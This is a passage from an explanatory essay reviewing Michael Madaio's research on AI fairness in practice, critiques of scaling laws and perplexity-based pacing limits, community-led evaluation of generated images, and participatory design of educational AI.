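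They interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone is committed to a social purpose. Some systems look for signs of trafficking in online advertisements, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work and ordinary migrant jobs. Someone concerned with prosecution may value detecting more cases, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about surveillance and false accusations. Both can sincerely endorse fairness and still disagree about whether to use these signs, and better training and a larger budget would not settle that disagreement.

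This is a good objection to any course that teaches fairness as a fixed body of knowledge, and Madaio and colleagues made a similar one in 2024. They criticised training that treats fairness as a metric to optimise and, drawing on Paulo Freire, argued that training should start from problems in learners' own work. One of their participants said that colleagues have different ideas of what is right.

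The objection is weaker against the claim about business limits. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose a field with strong shared commitments partly because commercial incentives can plausibly explain failures in technology companies. A practitioner who knows which test to run but doesn't get time to run it faces a gap in the ordinary sense. In other cases a team disagrees about what to test, and more time alone wouldn't settle the disagreement.

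### Whether "good enough" excuses companies

Pragmatic fairness could also make weak fairness work seem acceptable. Companies benefit from a low standard, and they create many of the constraints that are said to justify it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how critics accused corporate ethics programmes of "ethics washing", or exaggerating a company's interest in fair systems to protect its reputation. A researcher who advises practitioners on working within business limits may help make those limits seem natural.

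This dispute is older than *Pragmatic Fairness*. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) reported that people who brought practical methods to academic conferences on AI ethics sometimes met open disapproval. The paper drew on the idea of "tempered radicals", employees who change an organisation through small, persistent steps. On this view, a partial test this year can make a better one possible next year. But a company may be happy to stop after the partial test.

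Satisficing requires a threshold for what is good enough, so much depends on who sets it. An employee who runs the only test available has done something useful, and any blame for the missing data belongs to the company that withheld it. *Pragmatic Fairness* becomes an excuse if readers treat what one employee could manage as all that the public may expect of the company.

As a safeguard, Deng and colleagues suggest in their 2026 review that regulators require companies to justify trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. In the music example, the service would have to disclose that it tested only one country and explain why. Deng and colleagues also warn that companies can satisfy such rules with paperwork while changing nothing, so a regulator would need the power to reject a bad explanation.

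### What recurs across the research, and what is missing

The review covers 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 find that practitioners lack the necessary expertise or training. More than 100 describe guidance or tools as too abstract for daily work. Madaio's two main claims are thus among the most common findings in the field.

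The review also includes evidence that the limits set by business can change. Studies since about 2023 have described more dedicated roles, routine fairness tests and internal policies than earlier studies did. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Staffing and time for this work still lagged well behind those for product development.

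Agreement among so many studies is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a method. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can uncover reasons and obstacles that leave no public record, such as a worker's fear of raising a concern with a manager, but they are poor at measuring how common an obstacle is or whether removing it would make a product fairer. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit that they lacked interest or skill.

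Recruitment adds to the problem. In the second round of workshops for the 2023 collaboration study, 42 people responded to the invitation and six took part. Deng and colleagues suspected that the sensitive subject deterred some of them. Those who do take part may also notice more obstacles than their colleagues do, because they have tried to overcome them.

Some authors also study their own industry. The 2024 learning study's seven authors all worked for a large technology company at the time, and several had created responsible AI tools or training. They disclosed this and discussed how it might affect their analysis. Their jobs gave them contacts and an understanding of the work, but could also have made participants guarded or some conclusions awkward to publish. Industry employment can't explain the main pattern, since only about a fifth of the papers in the review had an author from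 industry. Five of the nine reviewers also work in industry, at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

The largest gap in this research is generative AI. Most of the studies examined predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative systems. A predictive model usually has a defined task and output, but a general language model can produce many kinds of output for many kinds of users, which makes it harder to decide what a fair output would be. Responsibility is also more divided. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know what went into it, a risk raised in the 2024 checklist study, and the model's developer may have no access to the data of the people who use the final product.

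The review names frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, as places researchers still need to study. Their speed and the stakes of their work may create different pressures from those at established technology companies. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, so there is also little evidence about Chinese developers. Deng and colleagues recommend following teams over long periods and observing them at work, but access remains difficult to get.

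## Views on how AI is measured and who decides its design

The teams in Madaio's interview studies struggled to choose a fairness metric, and few had a way to consult the people affected. In other papers he argues that these difficulties are connected, because people can disagree about what makes an AI system good, and choosing a metric means deciding whose views count.

### The argument about scaling laws

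A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's score on some metric improves predictably with more data, computing power or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The pattern is usually a power law. For example, if a model's prediction error is proportional to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of training data, each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, a fall of 21%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these patterns have held while models grew about a millionfold, and many developers and investors rely on them for major spending decisions.

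In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) question whether scaling curves show that a model is getting better for the people it affects. Fernando Diaz, the lead author, is a computer scientist at Google Research and Carnegie Mellon. They distinguish a model's true quality for a population (μ*) from the score that researchers calculate on a sample of data (μ). Nobody can observe μ* directly. For example, researchers may count how many of a predictive keyboard's suggestions users accept, but that is only a proxy for whether the keyboard helped them. Scaling studies show that μ rises with more training data, and proponents often conclude that μ* has risen too.

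Diaz and Madaio's case against that conclusion has four steps:

1. A score reflects the people in the evaluation data. Text from the web, for example, leaves out communities that get their information from radio.
2. As a dataset or a product's user base grows, it takes in more communities. A social network's early users tend to differ from those who join later.
3. Communities can want different things from a system. Researchers in India found that fairness there involves caste and religion, whereas popular fairness measures grew partly out of US discrimination law.
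4. The more communities a system reaches, the likelier it is that a single metric conflicts with what some of them value. Developers who keep optimising that metric may make the system worse for those people.

The last step draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For instance, schools that judge teachers by test scores encourage them to teach to the test.

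The risk of conflict can grow quickly with the number of communities. If any two communities have a 1% chance of wanting incompatible things from a model, independently of other pairs, the chance of at least one conflict is about 10% among five communities, which make 10 pairs. It rises to about 85% with twenty communities, because they make 190 pairs.

A hypothetical homework assistant shows what a conflict might look like. A larger version answers 85% of questions correctly, up from 70%, with the same gain for every group of users. Nine families in ten want full answers, and their average rating rises from 6 to 8 out of 10. The other tenth want hints that leave the child to do the work, and their average rating falls from 6 to 4 because the new version gives fewer hints. The overall average still rises from 6 to 7.6 (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4). A disaggregated evaluation of accuracy would not reveal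 the problem, because accuracy improved equally for both groups. The evaluators would have to ask each group what it wanted.

The evidence for the third step is strong. Diaz and Madaio cite international surveys of values, and studies in which people from different demographic groups disagreed about which messages were hateful. For the fourth step, which has less support, they cite a study in which models trained on a larger set of web images were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal, and another in which larger language models gave less truthful answers. Both studies found serious failures on a fixed test, but neither measured whether quality fell by a community's own standard as the model grew. Diaz and Madaio ran no experiment to test this.

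The second step is also a poor fit for the scaling curves that Diaz and Madaio criticise, because researchers who plot these curves normally keep the test data the same while the training data grows. More training data therefore adds no communities to the test. The argument applies better to products whose users become more varied as the products spread. Diaz and Madaio also mistakenly call the improvement in scaling laws superlinear, though their argument doesn't depend on this. In the example above, each further 21% improvement takes ten times as much data as the last.

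Diaz and Madaio suggest replotting scaling curves with metrics chosen by particular communities, or with test data collected by different communities. Developers could also track the group that fares worst by its own standards. In the homework example, this measure would fall from 6 to 4. But they concede that some groups hold toxic values, so a developer can't simply defer to whichever group is least satisfied.

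### Rising capability and the dispute over perplexity

*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* opens by warning that models may not continue to improve as datasets grow, "at least not for all people or communities". AI capability has not stalled, so anyone who read this as a forecast that it would was wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Such gains have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

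This supports scaling as a guide to what models will be able to do, though scale is not the only cause of their abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

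Capability tests also tend to use tasks on which people agree about the answer, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. Diaz and Madaio's argument matters more for tutoring, moderating speech or drawing a wedding, where quality is a matter of judgement. A higher score in mathematics can't show whether people in London and Lahore both prefer the new model.

Other researchers have found a gap between training scores and usefulness without considering values. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. These findings support the distinction between μ and μ*, but they don't show that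 communities disagree about μ*. Direct responses to Diaz and Madaio are harder to find. One survey of the field, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), lists their paper among the criticisms of scaling laws and summarises it as arguing that the laws fail in diverse real-world uses. Diaz and Madaio make a weaker claim, calling the laws "at best, incomplete" and possibly flawed.

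A dispute in late 2026 involves a different objection to using a single metric. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. Under his proposal, developers would agree on perplexity limits and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

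Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led a 2020 scaling-law study that Diaz and Madaio discuss, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls this kind of measure an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

There is evidence for each of the first two points. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity might only halve the speed of progress. To show how a company could game such a limit, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a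 pacing proposal* that it could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

Kaplan objects that models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do, a problem that better capability tests would help with. Diaz and Madaio's objection would remain even if the tests were perfect, because two communities that agree about what a model does can still disagree about whether it is an improvement.

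Cotra and colleagues report that OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own codebase. This choice of test data makes sense for tracking whether AI can speed up AI research, a central worry in the debate about pacing, but it would be a poor guide for a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor.

### Judging images with the people they depict

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), Madaio and three Google colleagues tried letting a community set the criteria for evaluating AI images, working with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. (Mark Díaz, the second author, is not the Fernando Diaz of the scaling paper.) The title refers to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a wink, in which a thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains that it was a signal to a friend. The paper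 argues that most tests of AI images are thin because they count skin tones or compare a picture with reference photographs.

Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images, and each participant judged their own set alone before joining a four-hour group workshop. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation". They found that people judged the images in five ways:

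| Dimension | Question | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | The model could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, showed no beaches |
| Specificity | Does the image show this group, or a similar one? | Saris looked northern Indian, not Marathi |
| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
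| Connotation | What does the image imply? | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

A computer can check the first fairly well, and the authors would keep thin measures for it. The others need to be judged by someone who knows the place. Even then, participants often couldn't say why an image was wrong, except that it had a certain "vibe", which makes it hard to write a scoring guide.

Workshop participants from the same country also disagreed with each other, which makes it harder to speak of a community's standard. Some Pakistanis wanted more images of women in Western clothes, to counter the view that their country is backward, while another thought the images should show what most women wear. One participant said ambassadors would want flattering images, but the group wanted stray cats and electricity poles. A woman from Kashmir, where Muslims are the majority, said that adding women in hijabs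 made images less diverse there, although it might make them more diverse elsewhere.

This is better evidence for Diaz and Madaio's third step than a survey of national values, since it shows people applying different standards to an AI model's output. It also makes the developer's task harder, because group discussion changed some opinions and filled gaps in knowledge but did not always produce agreement. Someone still has to decide how often the electricity poles appear. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method takes time and does not scale easily. They leave open how developers should use the results, and they did not test whether anyone would prefer a model built with them.

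### Participation and the history of local control

Madaio practised participatory design, or co-design, with families in Côte d'Ivoire, and has also become one of its critics. His writing on equity in educational technology goes back at least to *Equity Beyond Bias* (2019). In a 2021 paper on the risks of large general-purpose models in education, he and Su Lin Blodgett argued that the choice of training data brings in the teaching values of its sources. For example, a model trained on online courses and programming forums may absorb their ideas about how people learn. In another paper, he and his co-authors argued that AI was likely to worsen inequities in already unequal schools.

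*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which Madaio wrote with Fernando Delgado and others, examines how people take part in designing AI. One concern in the paper is that developers invite people to comment on a model's output but not on its purpose or training data. The public then appears to have agreed to a system whose main features it never discussed.

Madaio's *Who Controls the Curriculum for AI?* (2026), a short book chapter, takes this criticism further. He compares training data to a school curriculum, because the data shapes both what an AI tutor teaches and the values behind it. Americans have long fought over who controls the curriculum. Drawing on the historian Campbell Scribner, Madaio argues that campaigns for local control often used the language of parents' choice to hide racial and class bias. Recent campaigns to remove books from schools have disproportionately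 targeted books by or about women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. School board meetings are open to everyone in principle, but they favour people with free time, influence and skill in argument.

He fears that participatory AI could repeat this pattern. If a company asks families what they want from an AI tutor, it will probably hear the best organised families first, and a majority can outvote the pupils whom the schools already serve badly. He thinks collecting preferences by computer from millions of people doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has to meet anyone who disagrees. When many districts use a single model, each also has little control over it. Companies usually keep their training data secret, so the public can't easily comment on it.

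The best argument for participation is that decisions made without it are also unequal. *Students, Families, and Educators Should Decide the Future of AI in Schools* (Philly's 7th Ward, 2026) argues that new classroom technology too often arrives first in communities with the least power to shape it, without families knowing who built it or what data it collects. If those families have no say, the company and the school district decide for them. Chang et al. (2025), in *Co-designing AI with Youth Partners*, argue that designers have an ethical duty to involve young people from the start, partly because AI that supports group work can bring new forms of surveillance into classrooms. A pupil who first sees the finished product can object to a feature but probably can't stop the project. EdTrust's *Responsible AI in Education Begins with Centering and Listening to Communities* also calls for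 communities to help set rules before schools buy anything.

Organisers can also reduce the imbalance that worries Madaio. Qadri and colleagues' local partners looked for people from different religions, regions and social positions, rather than relying on whoever came to an open meeting. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), a study of educators, adds that participants need help with reasoning about AI, not just a chance to react to a proposal. Such help would narrow the advantage of confident speakers.

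The comparison with school boards is therefore strongest for open consultations and mass surveys. It is weaker for small workshops whose organisers seek out people with little power, but those organisers then decide who speaks for a community. The company can also still ignore the result, whereas a school board has legal authority over the schools.

Madaio wants to keep participation, but he asks designers to treat it as a political contest in which groups may have opposed interests, rather than as a search for consensus. He also notes that students and teachers have long rejected technology they found dehumanising, and suggests that the same tactics may be useful against educational AI. He calls for more democratic control over training data and output, but proposes no institution to exercise it and no rule for settling disputes, such as when one group of parents wants a book in the data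 and another wants it out. A school district could still take two practical demands from the chapter, that suppliers disclose their training data and that schools remain free to refuse educational AI.

### Alignment as a question of whose values

Madaio treats AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, as another version of this dispute. Diaz and Madaio note that the people who rate models' answers or probe them for harmful behaviour appeared to be largely based in the United States, and might not represent even that country. In another project, the researchers wrote their own training examples of good values, and acknowledged that doing the same for many cultures would be difficult. Hiring more varied raters would bring in a wider range of views, but a developer would still need a way to choose between conflicting ones. Diaz and Madaio doubt that existing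 methods, such as town halls and design workshops, can do this for systems with a worldwide public, and suggest that some technology should stay small and local. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, the paper on thick evaluations and the 2026 chapter do not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
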